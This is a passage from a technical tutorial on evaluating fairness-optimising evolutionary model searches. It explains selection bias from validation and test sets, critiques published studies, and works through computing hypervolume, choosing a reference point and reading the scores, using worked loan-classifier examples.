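The theory then guarantees only that the front has a model within 0.33 of the best error, which is almost useless. With 20,000 people, c falls to 0.016. The formula may also understate the uncertainty, because an evolutionary search doesn't fix its candidates in advance: each generation depends on earlier validation scores.

### Why the best scores are too good

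Typical errors are smaller than the worst case, but they still favour whichever models got lucky. Imagine 1,000 models that all have a true error of 0.25. On 200 validation people, the standard error of each score is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) = 0.031

If the models' measurement errors were independent and roughly normal, the best of the 1,000 would look about 3.2 standard errors better than it is, with a measured error of about 0.15. This gap is 1.5 standard errors for the best of ten models, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000, so selection has a substantial effect even in a small search.

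Real measurement errors are not independent, because all the models face the same people. If the validation set happens to contain many easy cases, every model looks better, and none gains an advantage over the others. With a correlation of ρ between the measurement errors of any two models, the effect for 1,000 models shrinks to about

3.2 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors

The correlation depends on how often the models disagree. If two models have the same true error e and give different answers for a share d of people, then

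1 − ρ = d / (2e(1 − e))

For models with an error of 0.25 that disagree on 5% of people, this is 0.13. The best of 1,000 then looks 1.2 standard errors too good, and its error looks like 0.21 instead of 0.15. The effect shrinks further when some models really are better than others, since selection then depends less on luck.

Gaps between groups are much noisier. Suppose a validation set has 20 good borrowers in one group, and the true positive rate is 0.8. Its standard error is

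√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.09

If the other group also has 20 good borrowers and the same true rate, the standard error of the difference is 0.13. A classifier with no true gap would then have an average measured gap of about 0.10. Reducing that standard error to 0.02 would take 800 good borrowers in each group.

In this example, the gap is about four times as noisy as the error rate measured on 200 people. The fair end of a front is therefore likely to hold up worse on new data than the accurate end, because the search collects models there whose gaps looked small by chance.

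### What published studies do

Many studies barely discuss this problem. Feurer and colleagues found only two earlier papers that tested how well fronts generalise. One used the naive approach, and the other reported only the optimistic front. The fairness studies below differ mainly in how many candidate models they evaluate on the test set before selecting among them.

Saini and colleagues score candidates by cross-validation on training data during the search, but then build the front from the test scores of all 1,000 models in a run. This is the naive approach, so the reported fronts are probably too good. The rival weighting schemes also get 1,000 models each, but the comparison may still be uneven. Each rival's models all use the same sample weights and differ only in their random seed, while the evolved models use different weights and their predictions probably differ from each other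 more often.

The more the models disagree, the more luck can improve the selected front. If the rivals' models disagreed on 5% of people and the evolved ones on 15%, the formula above would give selection effects of 1.2 and 2.0 standard errors. On 200 test people with an error of 0.25, this would give evolution an unearned advantage of about 0.03 in error. Saini and colleagues estimate evolution's advantage in hypervolume at about 0.13 when the fairness objective is SFN, and find a larger one for the parity gap, so luck probably explains only part of the result. They could have checked this for the evolved weights by choosing the front with the cross-validation scores that the search had already computed.

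In FairRF, d'Alosio and colleagues separate the roles of the data better, using 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. After the search, they retrain the non-dominated forests on the training and validation data together and score them on the test set. According to one passage in the paper, the search scores candidates on the test set, which would defeat the purpose of the split, so the code is worth checking before reusing the method. Retraining makes good use of scarce data, but the tested forests are no longer exactly the ones that the search selected.

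To compare FairRF with methods that return one model, d'Alosio and colleagues average the scores of all the forests FairRF returns. This average includes forests that have become dominated, so it avoids the naive approach's overestimation, although no user would deploy an average. Their hypervolumes are still optimistic, because a dominated model adds nothing to hypervolume and including it doesn't lower the result.

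Zhang and colleagues select networks on validation data and report the final population's hypervolume on test data. Test results can therefore determine which of the final networks count, out of 100 in the search with three objectives and 300 in the search with nine. This gives none of their own searches an obvious advantage over the others, because those they compare all end with 100 networks. It does give them an advantage over Multi-FR, a gradient-based method that returns a single model. In one comparison, the search counts as successful if at least one of its networks dominates the Multi-FR model on the test data, which could happen by chance.

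A longer search can also make a front worse, as it did on the small Student dataset, where test hypervolume fell during training with eight fairness measures. Returning the generation where it peaked would turn the test set into validation data.

| Study | Fairness measures optimised | Models the test set can choose from | Likely effect on the reported front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saini and colleagues | One per run | All 1,000 in a run | Too good, especially for methods with varied models |
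| d'Alosio and colleagues | One | Only the validation front, retrained | Slightly too good, because hypervolume ignores dominated models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two or eight | The final 100 or 300 | Somewhat too good, and favours sets over single models |

### A procedure

With enough data, it is worth setting aside a second validation set that the search never uses. Re-scoring the best few dozen candidates on this set and building the front from the new scores removes many of the models that scored well by chance, before the final test. Zhang and colleagues do something similar when they reserve an eighth of the data for choosing the members of their ensembles. On small datasets, the extra split may do more harm than good, and cross-validation during the search is the better option.

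Before opening the test set, freeze the following:

1. The returned models, as trained files with their approval thresholds. Any retraining on the combined data has to happen first.
2. The code for every measure, including the definition of the groups, the rule for undefined ratios and the settings for hypervolume.
3. At least one rule for choosing a model, such as the lowest error with an approval gap of at most 0.10.
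4. The same items for every rival method, with the same limit on the number of models each may return.

The next step is to score every returned model once. The results should include the validation and test scores of all these models, even the dominated ones, with the optimistic and pessimistic hypervolumes. They should also include, separately, the test scores of the model that the frozen rule chooses from the validation scores, since this is the performance a user would get. To judge how much of a result could be luck, readers also need the number of candidates that the search scored, and the number of people and positive cases in each group of the test set.

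If the test results lead to any change in the search, the old test set becomes validation data, and the new version has to be tested on data from different people.

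## Computing the hypervolume of a front

Testing a front produces a list of points, one for each model, and hypervolume turns this list into a single number. Every model dominates a box of possible results, which are all those no better than the model on any objective. The reference point, a deliberately bad result, closes the box on the far side. Hypervolume is the total volume that the boxes cover, counting overlaps once. For a set of points S and a reference point r,

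H(S) = volume of the union of the boxes [p, r], for all p in S

where [p, r] contains every point z with pᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ rᵢ on each objective i. With two objectives the hypervolume is an area. The choice of r affects the result, so two fronts are comparable only if they share a reference point.

Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele proposed the hypervolume measure in 1998. In *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (1999), they called it the "size of the space covered" and used it to compare search algorithms on packing problems with two to four objectives. Older papers also call it the "S-metric" or "Lebesgue measure", according to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020). These general optimisation papers do not optimise fairness measures, but the calculation is the same for any objectives.

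### Two objectives

Take the loan models A (0.15, 0.20), B (0.18, 0.10) and C (0.25, 0.04), where the first number is the error and the second the approval gap. With a reference point of (0.30, 0.30), their boxes have areas of 0.015, 0.024 and 0.013. The sum, 0.052, overstates the hypervolume because the boxes overlap. Sorting the models by error and cutting the region into vertical strips counts each area once.

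| Strip starts at | Error range | Width | Height (0.30 − gap) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| C | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.013 |
| Total | | | | 0.030 |

Model D (0.22, 0.12) adds nothing to the hypervolume because its whole box lies inside B's. But if simple code leaves D in the sorted list, the strip from 0.22 to 0.25 gets a height of only 0.18, and the total wrongly drops to 0.0294. The code should either remove dominated models first or use the lowest gap so far for each strip.

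Sorting n models takes time proportional to n log n, and adding up the strips then takes time proportional to n (*Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs*, 2026). The hypervolume is therefore quick to compute even for a huge front.

### What each model contributes

The search algorithm SMS-EMOA selects models by their exclusive contributions to hypervolume. For a model p in a set S,

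contribution of p = H(S) − H(S without p)

Removing A from the example lowers the hypervolume by 0.003, the area of the first strip. Removing B instead lowers it by 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.007, because A's box still covers the upper half of B's strip. Removing C lowers it by 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003. These three contributions add up to 0.013 of the total of 0.030, because at least two boxes cover the rest. For the same reason, removing both A and B lowers the hypervolume by 0.017, more than the 0.010 their separate contributions add up to.

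D contributes nothing, but it can still distort the other contributions. Including D lowers B's contribution from 0.007 to 0.0046, because D covers part of the area that would otherwise be lost when B is removed. The library moocore (2026) ignores dominated models by default when it calculates contributions. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that subtracting two large hypervolumes to get a small contribution loses numerical precision. Dedicated algorithms avoid this, and the University of Coimbra's *Hypervolume Indicator* page has code that calculates all the contributions for three objectives in n log n time.

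Contributions also help to reduce a front to fewer models, for example when every method in a comparison may return at most ten. Finding the ten with the highest joint hypervolume is NP-hard with three or more objectives. A greedy procedure instead repeatedly adds the model that raises the hypervolume most. Guerreiro and colleagues report that this always reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible hypervolume. In the example, it picks B first, then A or C, which add 0.003 each. This selection has to use validation scores.

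### A third objective

Now suppose the bank also wants a small equal opportunity gap, and the models score 0.10 (A), 0.15 (B), 0.05 (C) and 0.03 (D). The reference value is again 0.30. D has the smallest equal opportunity gap, so B no longer dominates it.

The region is now a solid, and we can slice it along the third objective, the equal opportunity gap. A model belongs to every slice above its own gap. The area of each slice's base is a two-objective hypervolume, which we can calculate with the strip method.

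| Equal opportunity gap | Height | Base without D | Volume without D | Base with D | Volume with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.000288 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0130 | 0.000650 | 0.0184 | 0.000920 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0230 | 0.001150 | 0.0254 | 0.001270 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0300 | 0.004500 | 0.0300 | 0.004500 |
| Total | | | 0.006300 | | 0.006978 |

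D raises the hypervolume by about 11%. All of the increase comes from the first three slices, because B is added in the last one and covers D's base completely. The hypervolume is the same whichever objective we slice along, so a useful test for new code is whether it returns 0.006978 for all six orders of the objectives.

### Faster exact methods

Slicing works for any number of objectives. A slice of a region with four objectives has a base with three, and we can keep slicing until only two are left. The running time of this method, HSO (hypervolume by slicing objectives), grows as n^(d−1) for n models and d objectives. It repeats work because it calculates every base from scratch, although each base differs from the previous one by a single model.

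Dimension-sweep algorithms update the base instead. In the example, the base starts at 0.0144 with D, then C adds 0.0040, A adds 0.0070 and B adds 0.0046. HV3D keeps the models that currently shape the base in a sorted tree. When HV3D reaches B, it deletes D from the tree because B now covers it. Each model enters the tree once and leaves it at most once, so the calculation takes n log n time.

WFG, named after the Walking Fish Group that developed it, uses the same additions recursively. Each one extends from the model's own value on the last objective to the reference point, so the total is

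0.0144 × 0.27 + 0.0040 × 0.25 + 0.0070 × 0.20 + 0.0046 × 0.15 = 0.006978

To find A's addition of 0.0070, WFG starts with the area of A's base, 0.015, and subtracts the part that C and D already cover. It worsens C and D until neither beats A on either of the two remaining objectives, which moves C to (0.25, 0.20) and D to (0.22, 0.20). The moved D dominates the moved C, so WFG discards C. D's box has an area of 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008, and 0.015 − 0.008 = 0.007. With more objectives, WFG calculates the covered part by calling itself. It is fast in practice because it discards many models at every level of recursion.

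Guerreiro and colleagues recommend different exact methods for different numbers of objectives:

| Objectives | Method | Worst-case growth in running time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | HV3D+, an improved HV3D | n log n |
| 4 | HV4D+, which updates a three-dimensional base | n² |
| 5 or 6 | HBDA-NI, which cuts the region into separate boxes | n³ |
| 7 or more | WFG or QHV, which splits the region around a chosen model | For WFG, between n^(d/2) log n and n^(d−1) |

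They took running times from experiments in earlier papers, so newer code may change the order above four objectives. moocore slices down to four objectives and then uses HV4D+, and its developers made this part much faster in May 2026. Memory can also be a limit. *Approximation of Box Decomposition Algorithm for Fast Hypervolume-Based Multi-Objective Optimization* (Watanabe, 2025) says that the memory box decomposition needs grows, in the worst case, as d × n^⌊(d+1)/2⌋. For 100 models and nine objectives, this is about 90 billion numbers.

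### Why exact methods don't scale

Timothy Chan's algorithm has the best known worst-case bound for four or more objectives. Its running time grows roughly as n^(d/3) for n models and d objectives. Guerreiro and colleagues found no available implementation. Zhang and colleagues' search with eight fairness measures and cross-entropy has nine objectives and ends with 300 models. Ignoring constant factors, Chan's bound is then about 27 million steps, while WFG's worst case is between 10¹¹ and 10²⁰. With 100 models and 26 objectives, even Chan's bound is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

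A much better algorithm is unlikely, because hypervolume can encode very hard counting problems. *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2008) proves this with a short construction. Suppose there are three switches and two rules, where the first rule requires switch 1 or 2 to be on and the second requires switch 2 or 3 to be on. Each rule becomes a box with one corner at the origin, which serves as the reference point. The box has length 1 in the dimension of each switch the rule mentions and length 2 in the others, so the two boxes measure 1 × 1 × 2 and 2 × 1 × 1.

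Both boxes consist of unit cubes, and each cube stands for one setting of the switches. Along each axis, the stretch from 0 to 1 means "off" and 1 to 2 means "on". The first box therefore contains exactly the settings where switches 1 and 2 are both off, which are the settings that break the first rule. The boxes share one cube, so their union has a volume of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and three of the eight settings break at least one rule.

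The same construction works for any number of switches and rules, so a method that computed hypervolume in time polynomial in both n and d could also count the valid settings in polynomial time. This counting problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a whole class of counting problems, and solving it in polynomial time would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen, 2018) cites a stronger result, which assumes the exponential time hypothesis (that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve). Under this assumption, any exact method needs n^Ω(d) time, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to the number of objectives.

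How fast it has to grow is less clear. In *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques*, Gorbachev and Künnemann (2023) prove a lower bound of about n^1.90 for the union of arbitrary boxes in four dimensions, under another unproved hypothesis. This bound is close to the n² of the best known algorithm. But lower bounds for arbitrary boxes don't carry over to hypervolume, because the boxes in a hypervolume all share a corner, and Chan's algorithm uses this to reach about n^1.33.

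Many objectives are only a problem if there are also many models. The inclusion–exclusion formula adds the volumes of the single boxes, subtracts the overlaps of all pairs, adds the overlaps of all triples, and so on. For A, B and C with two objectives, this gives

0.052 − (0.012 + 0.005 + 0.010) + 0.005 = 0.030

The formula has 2ⁿ − 1 terms for n models, whatever the number of objectives. Ten models need 1,023 terms, and 100 would need about 10³⁰. moocore has used this formula for up to 15 points since January 2026 because it is faster for small sets.

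### Estimating by random sampling

For larger fronts with many objectives, the usual solution is a Monte Carlo estimate. *HV-Net* (2022) describes the basic version, which scatters k random points over the box between the ideal point (the best value on each objective) and the reference point. If that box has volume V and the front dominates k′ of the points, the estimate is

H ≈ V × k′ / k

With p as the true share of dominated points, its standard error is

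V × √(p(1 − p) / k)

In the example with three objectives and all four models, V is 0.15 × 0.26 × 0.27 = 0.01053 and p is 0.66. With 10,000 points, the standard error is 0.00005, or 0.7% of the hypervolume. With 100 points, it is 0.0005, about three quarters of D's contribution of 0.00068. Halving the standard error takes four times as many points.

It helps to use the same random points for every front in a comparison. Most of the sampling error then affects all the fronts in the same way, and a front can never get a lower hypervolume estimate than one it dominates.

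The sampling box should also be as small as possible. An example in the moocore documentation estimates an area of 1.0570 with 100,000 points, and five repetitions give estimates from 1.0556 to 1.0637. Its sampling box runs from 0 to 2.1 on both objectives, although no model scores below 1. By the formula above, starting the box at 1 would cut the standard error from about 0.006 to 0.0013.

A different method gives better estimates in the same example, between 1.0569 and 1.0577. It draws lines from the reference point in random directions and measures the length of each line inside the dominated region. With two objectives, the area is π/4 times the average squared length.

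Plain sampling runs into trouble when the front dominates only a tiny share of the box, which can happen with many objectives. If the share is 0.001, then 10,000 points produce only about ten hits, and the standard error is 32% of the hypervolume. Bringmann and Friedrich avoid this by sampling only inside the models' own boxes. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Add up the volumes of all the boxes.
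2. Pick a box at random, with a probability proportional to its volume, and pick a random point inside it.
3. Estimate how many boxes cover this point by drawing boxes at random until one of them contains it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that a point in one box counts as 1, a point in two boxes as ½, and so on. Multiply the average by the total from step 1.

For A, B and C, the boxes add up to 0.052 and the average count is 0.577, which gives 0.030. After about 17n/ε² checks of whether a point lies in a box, the estimate has at least a 75% chance of being within a relative error ε of the true value. For 100 models and an error of 1%, this is about 17 million checks, regardless of the number of objectives. Reducing the probability of failure from 25% to δ multiplies the running time by about log(1/δ), according to *Approximating the least hypervolume contributor* (2008).

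Estimating hypervolume by sampling isn't worthwhile with few objectives. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) found that exact methods were faster than sampling with four objectives, took about as long with six, and were clearly slower with eight and ten. The tests used a confidence interval of 5/N for N points, and an interval of 1/N would take 25 times as many samples. In moocore's benchmarks (2025), its exact calculation takes milliseconds for thousands of points with three or four objectives. Most fairness studies optimise one or two fairness measures alongside accuracy, so they have no reason to estimate the hypervolume. Studies that use sampling because they have more objectives should report the number of samples and the standard error.

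### Why a dominating set always scores higher

Hypervolume owes much of its popularity to a property called strict monotonicity. A set X dominates a set Y if every model in Y has a counterpart in X that is at least as good on every objective, but not the other way round. If X dominates Y, and every model in X is better than the reference point on every objective, then

H(X) > H(Y)

If z is any point in the region that Y dominates, some model y in Y is at least as good as z, and some model x in X is at least as good as y, so X dominates z too. X's region therefore contains all of Y's, and H(X) is at least H(Y).

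We still need to find volume that X dominates and Y does not. Because Y doesn't match all of X, there is a model x in X such that every model in Y is worse than x on at least one objective. We can choose a positive number δ smaller than all of these shortfalls and smaller than x's distance from the reference point on every objective. X dominates the whole cube that extends from x by δ towards the reference point on each objective. No model in Y dominates any of the cube, since each is worse than x by more than δ on some objective. With d objectives, H(X) is therefore larger than H(Y) by at least δ^d.

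For example, {A, B, C} dominates {A, D, C} on error and approval gap, and their hypervolumes are 0.030 and 0.0254.

The condition about the reference point matters because models beyond that point add no hypervolume. Adding the classifier that refuses everybody (error 0.49, gap 0) to {A, B, C} creates a set that dominates the old one, but the hypervolume stays at 0.030 because 0.49 exceeds the reference point's error of 0.30. Excluding this classifier is welcome, but a useful model with an error of 0.31 would also add nothing. Code has to discard such models explicitly. Otherwise, a model at (0.35, 0.35), which is worse than the reference point on both objectives, could get a positive area of (−0.05) × (−0.05) = 0.0025.

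Bader and Zitzler called hypervolume the only indicator known to be strictly monotonic, but this is no longer true. Emmerich (2026), in *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets*, proves the property for another indicator, magnitude, which also rewards models that tie with the reference point on some objective. With two objectives it equals

1 + (X + Y) / 2 + H / 4

where X and Y are now the largest distances from the reference point on each objective. For A, B and C, these distances are 0.15 and 0.26, so they add 0.205 to the magnitude while the hypervolume adds only 0.0075. On objectives with such small ranges, magnitude mostly measures the two ends of the front. This makes it a poor replacement for hypervolume in the loan example, where the useful compromises lie in between.

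The converse of strict monotonicity is false, because a set can have a higher hypervolume than another without dominating it. B alone has a hypervolume of 0.024, and A and C together have 0.023, but neither set dominates the other. A bank that needs an error of at most 0.16 would have to choose the set of A and C, despite its lower hypervolume. B's higher hypervolume implies only that A and C together don't dominate it.

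Zitzler and Thiele paired hypervolume with coverage, which checks for dominance directly. Coverage is the share of models in one set that some model in the other set equals or dominates. {A, B, C} covers all of {A, D, C}, but {A, D, C} covers only two thirds of {A, B, C}, so the first set dominates the second. Between {B} and {A, C}, coverage is zero in both directions, and the 0.001 difference in hypervolume depends entirely on the reference point. Moving that point to (0.40, 0.40) reverses the order, with 0.066 for {B} and 0.074 for {A, C}.

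## Setting the reference point and reading a hypervolume score

Moving the reference point can change which of two fronts has the higher hypervolume. Let X be the loan models A (0.15, 0.20), B (0.18, 0.10) and C (0.25, 0.04), with error first and approval gap second. Let Y be two models from another search, J (0.14, 0.15) and K (0.20, 0.08). J dominates A, but no model in Y has a gap as small as C's, so neither set dominates the other.

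| Reference point | X | Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.30) | 0.030 | 0.031 | Y |
| (1, 1) | 0.807 | 0.787 | X |

For any reference point (r₁, r₂) that is worse than all five models on both objectives, the difference is

H(X) − H(Y) = 0.04r₁ − 0.01r₂ − 0.01

The 0.04 in front of r₁ is X's advantage at the fair end, where its smallest gap is 0.04 and Y's is 0.08. The 0.01 in front of r₂ is Y's advantage at the accurate end, where its lowest error is 0.14 and X's is 0.15. Moving the reference point outwards increases the contribution of these two advantages and leaves the area between the ends unchanged, so a distant point gives more weight to extreme models. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, the two sets tie at 1/3, and X has the higher hypervolume above that value and Y below it.

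A search can win a comparison by including a model that no bank would use. The most extreme model is the classifier that refuses everybody, which has an error of 0.49 and no gap. It adds nothing to the hypervolume when the reference point is (0.30, 0.30). When the reference point is (1, 1), its hypervolume is 0.51 on its own, and adding it to Y raises Y's hypervolume from 0.787 to 0.828, well above X's.

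### Four conventions

Fairness studies set the reference point in different ways. The table applies four of their rules to X and Y.

| Study | Fairness measures optimised | Rule | Reference point here | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saini and colleagues | One per run | 1 on raw scores | (1, 1) | 0.807 | 0.787 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two or eight | 1.1 after scaling | (0.261, 0.161) | 0.463 | 0.463 |
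| FaMOEL (Zhang, Liu and Yao) | A changing subset of 25 | 1.2 after scaling | (0.272, 0.172) | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| FairRF (d'Alosio and colleagues) | One | Worst observed value plus 0.5 | (0.75, 0.70) | 0.387 | 0.374 |

The scaling in the second and third rows uses a pooled front, which consists of the non-dominated models from all methods and runs, here J, B, K and C. On each objective, the lowest value on the pooled front becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the reference point were exactly 1 on each objective, J and C would add no volume because they would lie on the edge of the measured region, so both studies set it slightly above 1. A's gap of 0.20 is still beyond the reference point, so A adds no volume. After scaling, the rest of X is the mirror image of Y, so the two scores tie.

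Scaling multiplies every hypervolume by the same number, so it can't change a ranking by itself. But the reference point is fixed in scaled units, so a new scale moves it in raw units, which can change the ranking. Suppose we add a third method that returns only the classifier that refuses everybody. The pooled front now extends to an error of 0.49 and a gap of 0. With the 1.1 rule, X scores 0.741 and Y 0.543, although neither set has changed. If the third method instead returns an accurate but very biased model at (0.10, 0.50), Y scores higher, with 0.783 to X's 0.713.

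Adding a method to a comparison therefore means rescoring all the old ones, unless the scale was fixed before the first experiment. FaMOEL has the same scores in three comparisons with different methods, which suggests that Zhang, Liu and Yao used the same scale for all three. The FairRF rule has a similar weakness, because one bad model on any method's front can set the reference point for every method.

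Hypervolume scores from different papers are not comparable. On the COMPAS data, Zhang and colleagues report 0.136 for their search with two fairness measures, FairRF scores 0.137 with sex as the protected attribute, and FaMOEL scores 21.4. These scores use different objectives, scales and reference points, so the similarity of the first two is a coincidence, and the third does not show that FaMOEL is 150 times better.

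FairRF's scores are also hard to reproduce from the description. Every model on the fronts should be at least 0.5 better than the reference point on each objective, so with two objectives no hypervolume could be below 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But 38 of the 40 average scores that d'Alosio and colleagues report are below 0.25, and the lowest is 0.036. The calculation may have covered at least five metrics instead of two. With five, scores could be as low as 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031. The replication code should show how the scores were calculated.

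### What the theory says

Friedrich and colleagues study where a fixed number of models should lie on a known front to maximise hypervolume. Their results cover two objectives, and the simplest case is a straight front. If we scale this front to run from 0 to 1 on both objectives, the best set of n models includes both ends only if the reference point is at least

n / (n − 1)

on each objective. For ten models this is 1.11. With the reference point at 1, the ten best positions are 1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 10/11, and both ends stay empty. From 1.11 outwards, the best positions are 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1, however distant the point becomes. By this rule, 1.1 is far enough out for 11 or more models and 1.2 for six or more.

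The theorem is about the best possible set on a front whose ends are known, so it does not contradict the example with X and Y, where moving the reference point outwards kept changing the difference. Two real searches usually stop at different ends, and then the distance of the reference point keeps affecting the comparison.

Friedrich and colleagues also ask how well these sets represent the whole front. They maximise both objectives and look for the smallest factor δ such that every point on the front has a model within a factor of δ on both. For ten models on a straight front from 1 to 2, the best possible δ is 1.033, which maximising the hypervolume achieves when the reference point is about 0.03 beyond the ends of the front. With the reference point level with the ends, δ is 1.048, and at 0.11 or more beyond them it stays at 1.038. These differences are small, but maximising the hypervolume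 can give a much worse δ on fronts that bulge away from the ideal corner and have a far larger range in one objective than in the other.

On a curved front, the slope determines how densely the models should lie. A model halfway between two neighbours on a straight stretch adds a rectangle to the hypervolume, half as wide as the neighbours' difference in error and half as high as their difference in gap. If the neighbours differ by 0.04 on both objectives, the new model adds 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If they differ by 0.002 in error and 0.08 in gap, it adds only 0.00004. Hypervolume therefore increases little when models fill in a stretch where a small increase in error greatly reduces the gap. Leaving such a stretch sparse does little harm if users can choose the model at its fair end, but the front must include a model there.

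### Choosing a point

The easiest reference point to defend is the worst result that anyone would deploy. Suppose the bank rules out errors above 0.22 and gaps above 0.18. With the reference point at (0.22, 0.18), only B, J and K add volume, and Y has the larger hypervolume, 0.0038 to 0.0032. The useless classifier scores zero. If several users have different limits, using the loosest limit on each objective keeps every acceptable model in the comparison. A model exactly on a limit adds no volume, so the reference point should lie slightly beyond the limits.

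Setting the reference point before seeing the results is important because a researcher who tries several can often find one that favours the preferred method. Reporting the scores at a second, more distant point shows how much the ranking depends on the choice. With two objectives, researchers can also easily report where the ranking flips, which is at 1/3 in the example. Publishing the raw objective values of every front is even better, because readers can then calculate the hypervolume for their own reference point.

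### Hypervolume in many dimensions

FaMOEL's hypervolume covers cross-entropy and 25 fairness measures. After scaling, a model with the best known value on all 26 objectives would score

1.2²⁶ ≈ 114

The region between the best and worst values on the pooled front is a cube with a volume of 1. More than 99% of the possible volume lies outside this cube, where at least one objective is worse than it is for any model on the pooled front.

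The small margin beyond 1 strongly affects which models score well. An example is the comparison between a balanced model that scores 0.1 on every objective and a lopsided one that scores 1 on one objective and 0 on the rest.

| Objectives | Balanced model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1² = 1.21 | 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 |
| 26 | 1.1²⁶ = 11.9 | 1.2²⁵ × 0.2 = 19.1 |

The balanced model has a much higher hypervolume with two objectives, but the lopsided model has the higher one from 21 objectives upwards. If the lopsided model's one bad score is on the measure that the law requires the bank to control, its higher hypervolume is no reason to choose it.

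The size of a score is just as hard to interpret. Zhang, Liu and Yao report average hypervolumes for FaMOEL from 0.58 on the Titanic survival data to 75.6 on the law-student data. We can translate each score into a single model that has the same value on every objective and the same hypervolume. That value is 0.22 for Titanic and 0.02 for the law students, so a 130-fold difference in hypervolume corresponds to a fifth of the scaled range on each objective. On the law-student data, the three methods scored 75.6, 72.9 and 67.0, which translate to 0.019, 0.021 and 0.024. These small differences look like a clear win in the scores because hypervolume multiplies the distances from the reference point across all 26 objectives.

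### A fall that nobody has explained

Zhang and colleagues optimised cross-entropy and eight fairness measures. On four datasets (Default, Bank, Academics and Diabetes), the hypervolume rose when calculated over cross-entropy and those eight measures, and also over cross-entropy and eight other fairness measures. It fell when calculated over cross-entropy and all 16 fairness measures.

This can happen, though it looks impossible. Suppose each half has just one measure, and we ignore cross-entropy and set the reference point at 1. An early population has one model, which scores 0.4 on both measures. A later population has two specialised models, which score (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2).

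| | First measure | Second measure | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early population | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Later population | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The best score on each measure has improved, but the search has lost the only model that did reasonably well on both.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test any explanation for the fall in hypervolume, but a shifting scale can't be the cause, because each of the three curves uses a single pooled front for all generations. If the volumes are accurate, the later populations must have lost part of the region that earlier ones dominated.

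We can only guess why they lost it. The search may have replaced all-round models with specialists, as in the invented example. Alternatively, the scale may be the cause. With 17 objectives, few models dominate each other, so the pooled front probably contains some poor models that stretch the ranges. The reference point would then lie further out in raw units and reward extreme models, which later generations may have dropped. Overfitting seems less likely, because the hypervolume rose for both halves on the same test data.

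Three simple checks could separate these explanations. Using one raw reference point for all three sets would test the effect of the scale. Tracking the best all-round model in each generation would show whether the search had lost it. Leaving out one measure at a time would show which conflict matters most. Until someone runs these checks, the two rising curves are not evidence that any single model on these four datasets improved on all 16 measures.

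### What the score hides

Even with two objectives, equal hypervolumes can come from very different sets of models. X and Y tie under the 1.1 rule, but only X has a model with a gap below 0.05, and only Y has one with an error below 0.15. A short table of the lowest error at several limits on the gap shows this difference.

| Largest gap allowed | Lowest error in X | Lowest error in Y |
|---|---|---|
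| 0.05 | 0.25 | none |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

A higher hypervolume may also come from a part of the front that nobody would use. With the reference point at (1, 1), X alone dominates an area of 0.031, and Y alone dominates 0.011. C contributes 0.030 of X's 0.031, at errors of 0.25 or more. X's higher hypervolume is therefore irrelevant to a bank that rules out errors above 0.22.

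Hypervolume also weights error against bias, in a ratio that nobody chose. If we lower B's error by a tiny amount t, X's hypervolume grows by 0.10t, since B's gap is 0.10 below A's. If we lower B's gap by t, the hypervolume grows by 0.07t, since B's error is 0.07 below C's. Lowering B's error by one percentage point therefore adds as much hypervolume as lowering its gap by 0.10 / 0.07 = 1.4 points. This ratio is very different for the other models.

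| Model | Points of gap that one point of error is worth, at (0.30, 0.30) | The same at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 27 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.08 |

With the reference point at (1, 1), one point of error counts the same as 27 points of gap in A, but less than a tenth of a point of gap in C. These exchange rates depend on the reference point at the two ends of the front, and in the middle on which neighbours the search happened to find. A weighted sum also needs an exchange rate, but the user chooses it explicitly.

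### Other quality indicators

Other indicators measure one property of a set at a time, which helps to explain a difference in hypervolume.

Generational distance measures how close a set is to the best known front, usually by averaging each model's distance to the nearest point on it. Lower is better. Y scores 0 because both its models are on the pooled front. X scores 0.017 in raw units because A is 0.051 away from J. The indicator helps check whether a search has converged, but it ignores coverage, so a set containing only C would also score 0.

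Spacing measures how much the distances between neighbouring models vary, and again lower is better. If distance is the sum of the differences in error and gap, A is 0.13 from B and B is 0.13 from C, so X scores a perfect 0. Y also scores 0, as does any set of two models. Spacing can reveal clumps and holes in a large front, but it doesn't measure quality.

Pure diversity adds up how different the models are from each other, and higher is better. A wide range of models scores well even if they are all poor, as happened with the 26-objective search in Zhang, Liu and Yao's experiments.

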